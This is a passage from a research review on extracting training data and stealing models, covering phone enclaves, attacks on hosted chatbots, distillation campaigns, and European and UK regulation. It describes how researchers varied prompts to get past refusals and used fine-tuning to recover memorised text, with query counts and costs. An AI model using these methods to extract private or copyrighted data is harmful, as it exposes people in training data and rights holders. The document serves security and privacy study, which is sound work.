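so the graphics processor sees only h + r, and the enclave subtracts g(r) to get the right result. TEESlice processed between 41 and 86 images a second, with almost no loss of accuracy.

However, the 50% for full shielding does not show that it stops membership inference, because the attacker starts with a public model, makes few queries and sees only labels. Stronger label-only attacks, such as Wu and colleagues' single-query attack, have done much better on other models. The experiment does show that partial shielding leaks more than full shielding against the same attacker, but it excludes attacks that infer an enclave's contents from signals such as timing.

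Enclaves for language models have become faster since then. TZ-LLM runs a whole language model in a phone-type enclave with access to a specialised AI processor. Huang and colleagues report that it delayed the first token by 5.2% to 28.3% and slowed later tokens by 1.3% to 4.9%. Shielding only part of a model remains risky for language models too. The ArrowMatch attack recovered private weights from a disguised language model by comparing the disguised weights with public ones, much as Zhang and colleagues' attacker did with ShadowNet. Huang and colleagues also note that phones still lack a widely adopted enclave system that developers can use without special work.

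### From a stolen model to its training data

An attacker who has the weights of an app's model can extract private training data only if the developer trained the model on private data, the model memorised some of it, and an attack works on that kind of model. The app surveys did not test these conditions. Sun and colleagues assessed the financial damage from model theft and the risk that criminals could use a stolen model to fool face recognition. Nayan and colleagues mention membership inference as a possible consequence but did not test it on the apps' models. In their review, Huang and colleagues sort published attacks on phone models into five kinds, none of which recovers training data.

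*Breaking SafetyCore* (Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine, 2025) comes close to a test of training-data extraction from a shipped model. It studies SafetyCore, an Android service that detects sensitive images and whose model was presumably trained on such images. The researchers, from the company Skyld AI, extracted the model and used it to find ways of evading detection, but did not look for its training images.

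This literature describes no study or incident in which someone recovered a private training record from a model taken out of an app. This may be partly because such a result is hard to prove. An outsider who reconstructs a face from an app's model usually has no training set to check it against, so a convincing test would need the developer's help.

The experiment by Zhang and colleagues is the nearest substitute, since it tests membership inference on models that an app could contain. On UTKFace, a public collection of face photographs, an attacker with access to all the weights was right 59% to 63% of the time, which is a real but weak leak.

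A model's size also limits how much training data an attacker can extract from it. Sun and colleagues recovered models ranging from 60 KB to 20 MB. A 60 KB face detector could hold at most six photographs compressed to 10 KB each, even if it stored nothing else. Membership inference could still work on such a model, because the attacker needs only one bit of information, which is whether a person's photograph was in the training data.

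The surveys also rarely show whether a model's training data was sensitive. They report what models do, such as reading identity cards or checking that a live person is in front of the camera. The developer of an identity-card reader may have trained it on customers' cards or on artificial ones. Zhou and colleagues' nine test models included one that classifies skin cancer, which could have been trained on patients' records or on a public research collection.

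Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, is the clearest documented case of shipped models trained on sensitive data. According to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), Google trains the language models behind its suggestions and corrections on what users type. It uses federated learning, in which each phone keeps the typed text, calculates an update to a shared model and sends only the update to a server. The server combines the updates, and phones receive the improved model, so users receive weights shaped by other people's typing. *Federated Learning Of Out-Of-Vocabulary Words* (2019), which describes how Gboard can learn new words this way, acknowledges that the model may still memorise private text.

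Google responded by changing how it trained Gboard's language models. In February 2022 it introduced a Spanish model trained to limit the influence of everything any one user typed, and by 2023 it required differential privacy for all new federated training of Gboard's language models. The guarantee for the Spanish model corresponds to an ε of about 9.4 if δ is one in ten billion. At that level, the chance of guessing a random ten-digit number that only one user had typed could rise from one in ten billion to about one in 800,000. *Private federated discovery of out-of-vocabulary words for Gboard* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) reports a much stricter ε of 0.315 for finding new words in US English.

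An attacker can look for memorised text more directly in general-purpose language models on phones and computers, just by running them. *Living off the Local Model* (2026) describes how Chrome 148 can download Google's Gemini Nano to a computer when a web page first requests it. Google's Gemma 4 family also includes versions for phones. Noor and colleagues' test showed that models this small can leak training data. However, the researchers had fine-tuned their models on the private values, so the result is more relevant to a company that adapts a small model to customer records than to Gemini Nano or Gemma. Huang and colleagues describe the security of generative AI on phones as largely unexplored.

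### Models personalised on their owner's device

Keeping a model off users' devices makes sense when its training data belongs to other people. But if a keyboard learns only from its owner's messages, and neither the messages nor the adapted weights leave the phone, moving the model to a server could increase the risk. The provider would have to receive the messages or information derived from them, and a breach of its servers could expose many customers at once. Even without personalisation, a hosted keyboard would have to send what people type over the network.

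Stealing a personalised model may also gain an attacker little. Someone who can read the keyboard's weights can often read the messages on the same phone, which is much easier than extracting them from the weights. The theft matters more if deleted messages can still be extracted from the model, or if the phone backs up the weights online but not the messages. Someone who borrows the phone might also see a private address as a suggestion, without access to the weights.

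These advantages depend on the adapted weights staying on the phone. Federated learning keeps messages on the phone but sends out updates calculated from them, and someone who sees one phone's update may be able to infer what its owner typed. *Two Models are Better than One* (2022) argues that federated learning is not private for Gboard's next-word prediction. The system in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) uses both differential privacy and secure aggregation, which is designed to show the server only the combined update from many phones.

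Huang and colleagues found no research on attacks against models that train on users' phones, so the case for local personalisation rests mainly on the data staying on the phone. A developer can still separate the data used for the shared model from each user's own data, much as TEESlice does. The part of the model that every customer receives can be trained on public data or with differential privacy, while each phone trains and keeps a small personal addition.

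## Observed attacks on hosted language models

Attacks on commercial services test all of a provider's defences at once, including refusal training, output filters and query limits. Outsiders learn less about why an attack worked, because they cannot see the training data or switch off one defence at a time. Providers also replace their models often, so each result describes a service at the time it was tested. The two main studies attacked models from 2023 and 2025, and newer models have since replaced all of them.

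### ChatGPT in 2023

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues recovered more than 10,000 different passages of training data from ChatGPT for about $200. They used a type of request that looked harmless but made the chatbot stop behaving like an assistant and produce unrelated text, some of it memorised. According to Rijo's *Explaining regurgitation* (2026), the attack made ChatGPT emit training data at 150 times the normal rate.

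OpenAI does not publish its training data, so the researchers compared the model's outputs with a very large collection of public web text. They counted an output as memorised only if at least 50 consecutive tokens matched this collection exactly, which is extremely unlikely to happen by chance. The check misses memorised text that is not in the collection, so it cannot confirm a leak of a record that was never public. The personal details the researchers confirmed were already online.

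A query limit would have slowed bulk collection. An account limited to 100 queries a day would have needed 100 days to collect 10,000 passages, even if every answer had contained a new one. But about one in six of the tested outputs contained memorised personal information, so the same account could have collected some on its first day, although the attacker could not choose whose details appeared.

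The researchers told OpenAI about the attack roughly three months before they published it. ChatGPT later began to refuse the requests used in the attack or warn that they might break the terms of use. This blocked one way of extracting the memorised training data, which remained in the model's weights.

A later version of the paper, presented in 2025 at the machine learning conference ICLR, described a second attack. The researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to undo the training that makes ChatGPT behave like an assistant, and again recovered memorised text. Limiting chat queries does not prevent the fine-tuning. The provider would have to screen the examples that customers submit, which is difficult if they look harmless, or test each customised model for leaks before releasing it.

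### Books from four commercial models in 2025

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover whole books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They ran the experiments between mid-August and mid-September 2025. Like ordinary customers, they saw only the models' text output and had no access to token probabilities or beam search.

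The researchers first gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue. Gemini and Grok complied immediately. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers varied the request until one version worked, making up to 10,000 attempts. If a model's continuation roughly matched the book, they repeatedly asked it for more without supplying any further text.

The share of the book recovered counts only long passages that match the original almost exactly. The method joins matching runs of words separated by small gaps, discards any joined passage with fewer than 100 matching words, and divides the total matching words in the rest by the number of words in the book. The method tends to undercount, because it ignores shorter passages and may miss text that appears in the wrong order.

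The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The costs cover only the continuation queries.

| Model | Share of book recovered | Preliminary attempts | Continuation queries | Cost | Longest passage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 | 480 | $119.97 | 6,658 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 | 31 | $1.37 | 821 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | None | 171 | $2.44 | 9,070 words |
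| Grok 3 | 70.3% | None | 52 | $8.16 | 6,337 words |

Even the 4.0% from GPT-4.1 is about 3,200 words, while the longest exact passage in the 2023 attack on ChatGPT was slightly over 4,000 characters, or roughly 700 words.

Claude also reproduced at least 94% of three other books, *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. But most of the experiments recovered 10% or less of a book. Grok reproduced 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, while GPT-4.1 reproduced none of it but wrote new scenes with the same characters. None of the four models could continue the opening of *The Duchess War*, a romance novel. As expected, they also failed on a novel published in July 2025, after their training data ended. This supports the view that the successful extractions came from memorised text.

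Ahmed and colleagues warn against ranking the models by these results, because they chose different settings for each model and mostly reported the run that recovered the most text. GPT-4.1's low figure partly reflects its refusal to continue after the first chapter. The researchers recovered more when they started afresh at each chapter and retried after refusals. A low figure may therefore understate how much a model has memorised.

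### Whether a query limit would have stopped the book extractions

The next table adds the preliminary attempts to the continuation queries and shows how long each extraction would have taken under a limit of one query a minute, as in OWASP's example, and under a limit of 100 a day, as in earlier calculations.

| Model | Total queries | At one query a minute | At 100 queries a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
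| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 738 | 12 hours | 8 days |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,210 | 3.6 days | 53 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 172 | 3 hours | 2 days |
| Grok 3 | 53 | 53 minutes | Under a day |

The limits in force in 2025 did not prevent these extractions. Ahmed and colleagues report that their runs ended with a refusal, a closing phrase such as "The End", a server error, or the end of their own query budget. They do not mention a provider's rate limit. They used the interfaces that providers sell to software developers, whose products may send far more queries than one person typing into a chatbot.

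The table leaves out the effort the researchers spent finding settings that worked. For Gemini, they tried nine combinations of two settings on this book. If each run had taken 171 queries, all nine would have taken about 1,500, or just over two weeks at 100 a day. Someone repeating a published attack could skip most of this work.

The number of queries is also a poor measure of how much text a user can extract. The book has about 80,000 words, so Grok produced about 1,100 matching words per continuation query and Claude about 160. A limit on generated text would slow extraction from the two models more equally. At 2,000 words a day, a complete copy would take 40 days from either. But the limit would also hinder people who use the service to write software or translate long documents.

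Query limits work better when the model also refuses most requests. It took 5,179 attempts to get GPT-4.1 to start the first chapter. If each of the book's 17 chapters took as many, an attacker would need about 88,000 attempts, which would take one account almost two and a half years at 100 a day. This is only an illustration, since later chapters might need fewer attempts. An attacker with 50 accounts could make the same number of attempts in 18 days.

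### Campaigns with thousands of accounts

In 2026, AI companies reported campaigns in which competitors used many more than 50 accounts to collect a model's answers, then trained their own models on them, a method called distillation. The aim was model stealing rather than training-data extraction, but the reports show how many accounts a determined organisation can obtain and how many queries it can send.

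The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, sent through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies: over 150,000 to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax. The campaigns targeted skills such as coding, reasoning and using software tools. One network that resold access to Claude ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

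The 24,000 accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each with Claude, slightly fewer than the 738 queries that Ahmed and colleagues needed to extract one novel from it. A per-account limit low enough to catch the average account in the campaign would therefore also catch many legitimate customers.

Anthropic recognised the campaigns by comparing accounts. Some shared payment methods or sent requests in synchronised patterns, and many sent variations of the same request. It also used network addresses and other technical records, and in some cases other companies had seen the same activity on their services. Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still under way, but had already counted millions of exchanges. When it banned an account in one of the reseller networks, another replaced it.

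Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that Google detected, in real time, a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts. The senders were trying to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, which the service normally only summarises. Google says that its systems protected the reasoning and that such attacks do not usually put ordinary users at risk.

Later reports describe larger campaigns. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports 151 million exchanges in a single campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba. A joint warning from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), says that six companies have taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024.

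Outsiders cannot easily check who was responsible. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, pointed out that OpenAI offered no hard evidence when it linked part of another campaign to Moonshot AI. But for judging query limits, the numbers of accounts and exchanges matter more than who sent the queries, and the provider can count those from its own records.

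If someone used 24,000 accounts for training-data extraction, a limit of 100 queries a day per account would still allow 2.4 million queries a day in total. At that rate, the 4.6 million queries needed to extract a passage with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each response would take two days, instead of 126 years with one account. Reaching Liu and colleagues' threshold of 4.3 billion queries would still take almost five years.

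Cost would stop many attackers sooner than the limit. Ahmed and colleagues paid an average of 1.4 cents per continuation query for Gemini. At that price, 4.6 million queries would cost about $66,000, which is a lot to spend on one person's phone number. A passage that appears once in 1,000 tries would cost only about $66. Shorter queries would be cheaper, and an attacker using stolen payment details might not pay at all.

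Providers have responded by acting against whole networks of accounts. OpenAI now bans several thousand to tens of thousands of linked accounts in a week, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had reduced the amount of data harvested by about 90–99%.

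This is a large improvement against distillation, which needs a lot of data, but it may matter less for extraction. If a 99% reduction applied to a campaign of 151 million exchanges, about 1.5 million would remain, roughly 2,000 times as many as the Claude extraction needed. An extraction attempt is also small enough to go unnoticed among normal traffic, although thousands of accounts asking about the same private person would form a recognisable pattern. The companies have not reported how well their detection systems find such attempts.

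### How often models reproduce training data in ordinary use

In normal use, chatbots very rarely reproduce long passages of their training data. The best-known evidence comes from the copyright lawsuit that *The New York Times* and other news publishers brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. OpenAI had to give the publishers 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations, and experts for both sides searched them for copied articles.

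OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed on 4 September, says that its expert found 24 cases of verbatim copying. Dividing 24 by 20 million gives 0.00012%, a figure that news reports have since repeated widely. The filing also gives the rates that the publishers' own experts found:

| Works searched for | Rate of verbatim copying |
| --- | --- |
| *The New York Times* and the Daily News group | 0.00011% |
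| Ziff Davis | 0.00002% |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | 0.000008% |
| *The Intercept* | 0.000002% |

These add up to 0.00014%, which is close to OpenAI's figure, although the experts may have used different methods. The longest copied passages they found were 29 and 43 words long. In a related case about books, OpenAI put the rate at no more than 0.00007% and said the copied text was typically a few dozen words long, according to MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors’ US copyright claims* (2026).

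The two sides therefore disagree more about what the count means than about the count itself. OpenAI argues that copying is extremely rare. According to PPC Land, the publishers argue that the companies copied more than 10.8 million articles to build their products, regardless of what the models later produced.

The publishers also allege that OpenAI deleted conversations especially likely to contain copied articles, and they have asked the court for sanctions. In March 2026, the court ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million conversations from before it introduced a filter against such copying, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). PPC Land reports that the experts' opening reports identified 68 alleged cases in 108 million conversations, or about 0.00006%. This rate is no higher than in the first 20 million, even though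 the other 88 million predate the filter. The filter could still be useful, because few users may have asked for articles before it was introduced.

A very low rate can still mean many copies. Tobitt (2025) reports in *OpenAI ordered to share 20 million ChatGPT user logs with news publishers* that the 20 million conversations were less than 0.05% of those OpenAI had stored. If the rate were the same across all stored conversations, every ten billion would include about 12,000 with passages copied from these publishers.

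The main problem with using this rate to judge a defence is that it includes conversations in which nobody was looking for training data. Someone who asks for a recipe is unlikely to receive an old news article, so their conversation lowers the rate without testing any defence. A security test needs to measure how often deliberate attempts succeed, rather than how often ordinary users come across copied articles.

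According to OpenAI's filing, the company's expert sent prompts about 710 randomly selected articles and found no copying in more than 68,000 answers. He then tried to force copying of 19 articles, using more than 9,400 prompts, or about 500 per article. On average, he recovered 2.3% of each article's text.

Experts for three of the publishers or publisher groups sent more than 250 million prompts. They also used models that are not available to the public and settings that ChatGPT does not offer. OpenAI says they recovered parts of fewer than 2.6% of those publishers' articles, and on average less than 4.4% of the text of each partly recovered article. For *The New York Times* alone, which claims about six million articles, 2.6% would be about 157,000 articles.

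These results are much less dramatic than the extraction of whole novels, but they are consistent with it. Most news articles have had far fewer copies and readers than *Harry Potter*, and the tests covered different models. OpenAI also chose which results to emphasise in its filing, and had earlier accused the *Times* of manipulating prompts to force copying. Such prompts are a poor guide to normal use, but a security test requires them. Some cases involve simple prompts instead, including one in which a Munich court ruled against OpenAI.

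Counting copied text is also difficult because the text may not come from the model's weights. Rijo explains that a chatbot with web search can fetch an article and quote it, and that the answer may look the same as one from memory. Such an answer is not evidence of memorisation. To prevent it, a provider has to control which pages the chatbot retrieves and how much it quotes.

### What hosting allowed providers to do afterwards

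Measuring ordinary use in the court case was possible only because OpenAI hosted the model and kept records. If ChatGPT ran entirely on users' computers, nobody would have 20 million conversations to search. A provider can use the same kind of records to investigate a leak and find out who else received the leaked text.

The records are sensitive because they contain what users typed, which may be more private than the training data. OpenAI had resisted the order on privacy grounds, and it removed identifying details before handing over the 20 million conversations. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that the *Times* had originally asked for 1.4 billion. Hosting can therefore protect the people in the training data while creating a new privacy risk for users.

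OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a campaign that the company disrupted in 2026, in which attackers manipulated the model into reproducing reasoning that the service normally hides. According to the report, they did not break into a database or gain direct access to stored conversations.

A provider can block a known attack for every user at once, but it may not do so quickly or successfully. Ahmed and colleagues told Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI about their results on 9 September 2025, and the first three acknowledged the message. Three months later, the same method still worked on some of the four systems.

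By late November, Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chatbot's menu. Ahmed and colleagues do not say that their findings were the reason, and companies routinely retire older models. A provider can withdraw a hosted model completely, but this is no longer possible for Llama 3.1 70B, the open model that had memorised the same *Harry Potter* novel.

A replacement model may have memorised the same text or more. Comparable public tests of book extraction on the models of 2026 are scarce, so it is hard to tell whether they are better protected. Providers have published more about protecting their models' hidden reasoning. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract this reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the Japanese newspaper 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表*, 2026).

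This suggests that a provider can greatly reduce a specific kind of leak within a few months, at least against the attacks it tests. But hidden reasoning may be easier to protect than memorised records, because the service generates the reasoning for each answer and can check whether the answer repeats it. To check for leaked training data, the service would need to know which of the many training records are private and recognise them even when slightly changed.

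### Famous books and private records

A famous novel is one of the easiest texts to extract. Websites quote it and pirate libraries copy it, so the same sentences may appear many times in a model's training data. Ahmed and colleagues also made extraction more likely by choosing mostly books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised well. Their results show that a commercial service can leak a long text, but they don't measure how often it leaks an average one.

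By contrast, the researchers could not get any of the four models to continue *The Duchess War*, even though, like the other older books in the study, it was in Books3, a collection of pirated books that developers have widely used for training. This is only one book, and the developers may have left it out of their training data, but the result fits the evidence that repetition strongly increases memorisation.

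An attacker can look up a novel's opening and check the model's answers against the printed text, but usually cannot do either for a private record.

The measurements used for books and articles would not detect a leaked private record. Ahmed and colleagues counted only passages of at least 100 words, and the experts in the *New York Times* case searched for news articles, so a conversation that revealed someone's home address would not have counted in either study. People therefore cannot infer much about the risk to their own private data from the low rate of copied articles in ordinary use.

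Rare records can be extracted even though less famous books are difficult to extract. The 2023 attack on ChatGPT produced people's contact details even though the attackers knew none of the surrounding text, and earlier tests on GPT-2 and small fine-tuned models also recovered rare personal details.

To test the risk directly, a provider could invent realistic personal records and add them to a commercial model's training data, some once, some ten times and some 100 times. Independent researchers could then try to extract them through the ordinary service, with its usual query limits and filters. Because the records would be fictional, the provider could share them afterwards so that the researchers could check their results without exposing anyone.

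## What regulators, courts and data custodians accept as protection

Regulators, courts and health data custodians usually have to judge a model without the kind of independent test just described. Their decisions are reasoned judgements about risk or law, not measurements of how well a defence works. A data protection authority asks how likely someone is to extract personal data from a model, while a copyright court may ask only whether the model contains a copy of a protected work.

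### When European law treats a model as anonymous

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people but not anonymous information. If a trained model is anonymous, a company can publish it or put it in an app without further duties under the GDPR. Otherwise, everyone who supplies or uses the model must have a legal basis for doing so, keep it secure and respect the rights of the people in the training data.

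In September 2024, the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national authorities, whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous. The EDPB replied in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that it does not always, and that national authorities have to decide case by case.

A model whose purpose is to reveal personal data, such as a voice generator trained to imitate a particular person, cannot count as anonymous. For any other model, two likelihoods must be insignificant for every person in the training data. One is that someone extracts the person's personal data directly from the model, and the other is that someone obtains it through queries, on purpose or by accident. A single extractable medical record can therefore prevent a model from counting as anonymous. Liu and colleagues' guarantee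 in bits is strict in the same way.

Authorities must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the model's owner or anyone else. Relevant factors include who can access the model, what an attacker may already know, the time and money needed to find out more, and how the technology is developing.

The EDPB doesn't give a figure for an insignificant likelihood. It refers to *Breyer*, a 2016 case in which the EU Court of Justice treated a risk as insignificant if identifying the person would be illegal or would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour. A provider might argue that the $66,000 estimated in the previous section is a disproportionate amount to spend extracting a phone number that a model produces once in a million tries. The argument is much weaker for a phone number that appears once in 1,000 tries, which costs about $66 to extract.

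Hosting helps only partly with this test. The EDPB wants assessments to consider direct access to the model, including by people not meant to have it. It adds that output controls may make queries safer without protecting against someone who holds the model. But it accepts that an authority may reach different conclusions about a public model and one that only employees can use, and may require different levels of testing for each.

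The research the EDPB cites is mostly about attacks, such as extracting text from GPT-2 and ChatGPT and reconstructing faces from confidence scores. It is good evidence that models can leak training data, but it doesn't show how much a query limit or hosting reduces the leakage. The EDPB is also cautious about companies' own tests, treating a model's success against a known attack as evidence of resistance to that attack only.

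### The French guidance on enclosing a model in a system

The French data protection authority went further in July 2025, when it announced new guidance and suggested that companies could avoid processing personal data by building robust filters into the system around a model (CNIL, 2025). The full method is in CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026).

The method starts with the model alone. A company that has trained a model on personal data must look for signs that the model may have memorised some of it. These include names or exact dates of birth in the training data, duplicated or unusual records, many weights relative to the amount of data, and training without differential privacy. One strong sign can make attack tests necessary, but finding none does not rule out memorisation. CNIL expects that most models trained on personal data will need tests.

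It recommends starting with easy attacks and moving on to harder ones. Suppose a hospital takes a language model trained on public text and fine-tunes it on medical reports from which it has removed the patients' names. Simple queries then extract personal data from the public text, but nothing from the reports. The hospital can stop there and assume that the reports are just as easy to extract, or try harder attacks to find out whether they are. The result affects how strongly the hospital has to protect the model, because the reports are confidential and the public text is not.

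If the model isn't anonymous, the company can still try to build a system around it whose use falls outside the GDPR. CNIL lists four kinds of measures. The strictest is to prevent any user, even a malicious one, from accessing or recovering the model by any means reasonably likely to be used. The others are restrictions on who can use the system, changes to the model's outputs, and security measures such as encryption, access logs and strong authentication.

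| | The model alone | A system around a model that is not anonymous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What must be insignificant | The likelihood of extraction, including by someone with direct access | The likelihood of extraction through use of the system |
| Are attack tests required? | In most cases | In all cases |
| What falls outside the GDPR if the analysis succeeds | The model, and systems based only on it | Use of the system |

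Tests of the system may include attempts to reach the model through it, to make it reproduce training data, to infer whether a record was in the training data, and to reconstruct records. CNIL says the assessment must cover attacks whose results depend on chance. A company that sends each test prompt to a language model only once could therefore wrongly conclude that its system is safe.

The exemption does not cover the model inside the system. A developer that supplies a model containing personal data still has duties under the GDPR, even if the customer plans to run it inside a protected system.

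An ordinary phone app would be unlikely to meet the condition that users cannot recover the model, since researchers have copied models out of many apps with widely available tools. A hosted model is more likely to meet it, but CNIL warns that restricting access does not automatically make the likelihood of extraction insignificant, and that contracts forbidding misuse can only supplement technical protection.

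CNIL based its guidance partly on a consultation. According to its *Questionnaire sur l’application du RGPD aux modèles d’IA* (2025), it asked AI providers, users and others in June 2024 about the risk of identifying people and how to test for extraction. Their replies are informed opinion, and some of the companies that could reply have an interest in keeping their models outside the GDPR. CNIL does not specify what result counts as passing the tests, and it gives no measurements of how well filters work. It also recognises that users may get around filters, as Ippolito and colleagues did by obtaining near copies.

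The quality of protection therefore depends heavily on each company's own tests. CNIL is trying to make these tests easier through PANAME, a project with the French cybersecurity agency and other partners to build software that assesses whether a model processes personal data.

CNIL also recommends that companies recheck their analyses regularly, because an analysis can turn out to be wrong as attacks improve. After a leak, a company should stop further extraction and, where possible, find out whether anyone has exploited the weakness. If the leak is a data breach that may put people at risk, the company must notify CNIL within 72 hours. A company that tested its model properly may escape liability if an unforeseeable advance made the extraction possible, but in serious cases CNIL can require it to retrain or remove the model. The company can comply with such an order much more easily if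 nobody outside it has a copy of the model.

### Query monitoring in the UK guidance

In its *Guidance on AI and data protection* (2023), the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) says that customers who can reach a model only through an interface cannot carry out white-box attacks but may still attempt black-box ones. The ICO suggests monitoring their queries for suspicious activity, investigating it promptly and suspending accounts if necessary. It mentions rate limiting as a related security technique.

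A provider that gives customers the whole model will find it harder to monitor its use. The ICO says the provider still has to assess and reduce the risk to people in the training data, which may require working with customers to understand how they use the model.

This advice also relies on research about attacks. The ICO's examples of model inversion are a model that recommends doses of a blood-thinning drug and facial recognition. Monitoring is well suited to detecting these attacks if they involve thousands of similar queries, but it is less likely to catch attacks that use a single query.

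### When a model may leave a secure research environment

Medical researchers often have to analyse patient records inside a secure research environment, a computer system from which they cannot copy data. When they want to take out a table or chart, trained staff check that it doesn't reveal anything about individual patients. The staff cannot check a neural network in the same way, because nobody can tell by reading millions of weights whether they contain a patient's record.

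GRAIMATTER, a British research project, drew up recommendations for trusted research environments. The *GRAIMATTER Green Paper* (Jefferson, Liley and colleagues, 2022) advises staff to have a model tested with attacks before they release it. The alternative to release is to keep the model on a controlled server and let outsiders query it.

Staff can find a problem with some models without running an attack. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, diagnoses a new patient by looking up the most similar patients in its training data. The model therefore contains its training records, and anyone who exports it exports them too. A support vector machine, another common type of classifier, usually contains some of its training records.

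The SACRO project developed software for checking research outputs, including trained models. Smith, Preen and colleagues (2022) describe the tools for models in *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments*. One set helps researchers avoid risky settings during training. A decision tree, for example, sorts patients into groups using a series of questions about them. If a final group contains only one patient, the tree may reveal that person's diagnosis to anyone who knows the answers. The software can warn researchers when they set the minimum group size too low.

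The other set attacks the finished model. In one test, the software gives an attacker the model's outputs for records known to be in the training data and for others that are not. The attacker trains a second classifier to tell the two groups apart, and the software measures how well the classifier does on further records. The test is deliberately severe, because a real attacker would rarely have such good examples to learn from. The tools also include the LiRA attack.

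These tests have a better experimental basis than a general recommendation to restrict access, because they measure the model that researchers want to release. But they mainly suit models trained on tabular data. A model that passes a membership inference test could still reproduce a sentence from a patient's letter. Resisting one attack may also be weak evidence that a model will resist another, as the tests of MemGuard showed.

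Controlled queries offer different protection, since the weights stay on the server. They could work better for a research environment than for a public chatbot, because the environment's operator can check each user's identity and require a named institution to take responsibility. This makes it hard for one person to open thousands of accounts. A limit of 100 queries a day per account would then hold each attacker to roughly that number, unless several approved users worked together.

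### Tests on models trained on health records

Two studies from 2025 tested whether models trained on health data memorise it. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* examines models trained further on medical texts, standard medical exam questions and clinical data, including more than 13,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System. Memorisation was common in all three settings, and more common than earlier studies had reported for general-purpose models.

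The researchers distinguish between useful, uninformative and harmful memorisation. A doctor may want a model to reproduce a treatment guideline exactly, and repeating a hospital's standard disclaimer does no harm, but repeating details from a patient's record is harmful. A custodian can't judge the privacy risk from the overall rate of memorisation, because much of the repeated text may not be about anyone.

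Hospitals also train models on sequences of coded diagnoses, tests and treatments instead of written notes. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025), Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues developed black-box tests for such models and applied them to a publicly available model trained on records without names or other direct identifiers. The tests distinguish memorisation from ordinary medical prediction. A model that predicts insulin for a patient with diabetes may simply have learned how doctors treat diabetes, but one that predicts a rare diagnosis that nothing else in the record suggests may have memorised that patient's record.

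The more the attacker already knew about a patient, the more likely the model was to reveal something else about them. The researchers argue that an attack poses little practical risk if it requires the dates and results of a dozen laboratory tests, because someone with that much of a patient's record hardly needs the model. This matches the European test, which considers the information an attacker could reasonably obtain. The argument is less reassuring if the attacker is an insurer or a former partner who already has part of the record and wants the rest.

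These tests use only the model's outputs, so hosting the model would not by itself prevent the leaks they can detect. A custodian could run the same tests on a model that will stay on a server, with its query limits and other restrictions in place. However, results for one public model don't show how much another hospital's model has memorised.

### When memorised text in the weights is itself a copy

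In November 2025, by contrast, the Munich Regional Court ruled that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained illegal copies of the lyrics of nine German songs (LG München I, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*, 2025). GEMA, which manages music rights for songwriters and publishers, had brought the case against OpenAI.

Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained the models on the songs. GEMA's lawyers had asked the chatbot for the lyrics in a few simple questions, with web search switched off, and received clearly recognisable versions. OpenAI argued that users can provoke such answers, and presented as an example a puzzle of 13 small tasks whose answers together formed lines from two of the songs. The judges thought the puzzle had little in common with GEMA's simple questions. They also ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were long and complex.

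GEMA obtained direct evidence that the models had memorised the lyrics, though it did so through a hosted service. The court also relied on published research, including the extraction of training data from GPT-2.

The judges then had to decide whether memorised lyrics legally count as a copy. Under German law, a copy is any physical fixation of a work that can make it perceptible to people, directly or with technical help. OpenAI said that its models' weights reflect patterns learned from the whole training set. LG München I held that it doesn't matter how the weights store the lyrics, as long as the model can reproduce them recognisably, so nobody has to identify the particular weights that contain a song. It compared the weights to an MP3 file, which discards part of the sound but is still a copy of the music, and to a type of image file that spreads a picture's information throughout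 the file.

The court added that a copy can exist even if perceiving the work requires special knowledge, such as full access to the model's weights. Under this reasoning, a provider can't end the infringement by hiding the weights or limiting queries. An output filter might prevent further infringing answers, which the court treated as a separate violation, but the lyrics would still be in the model.

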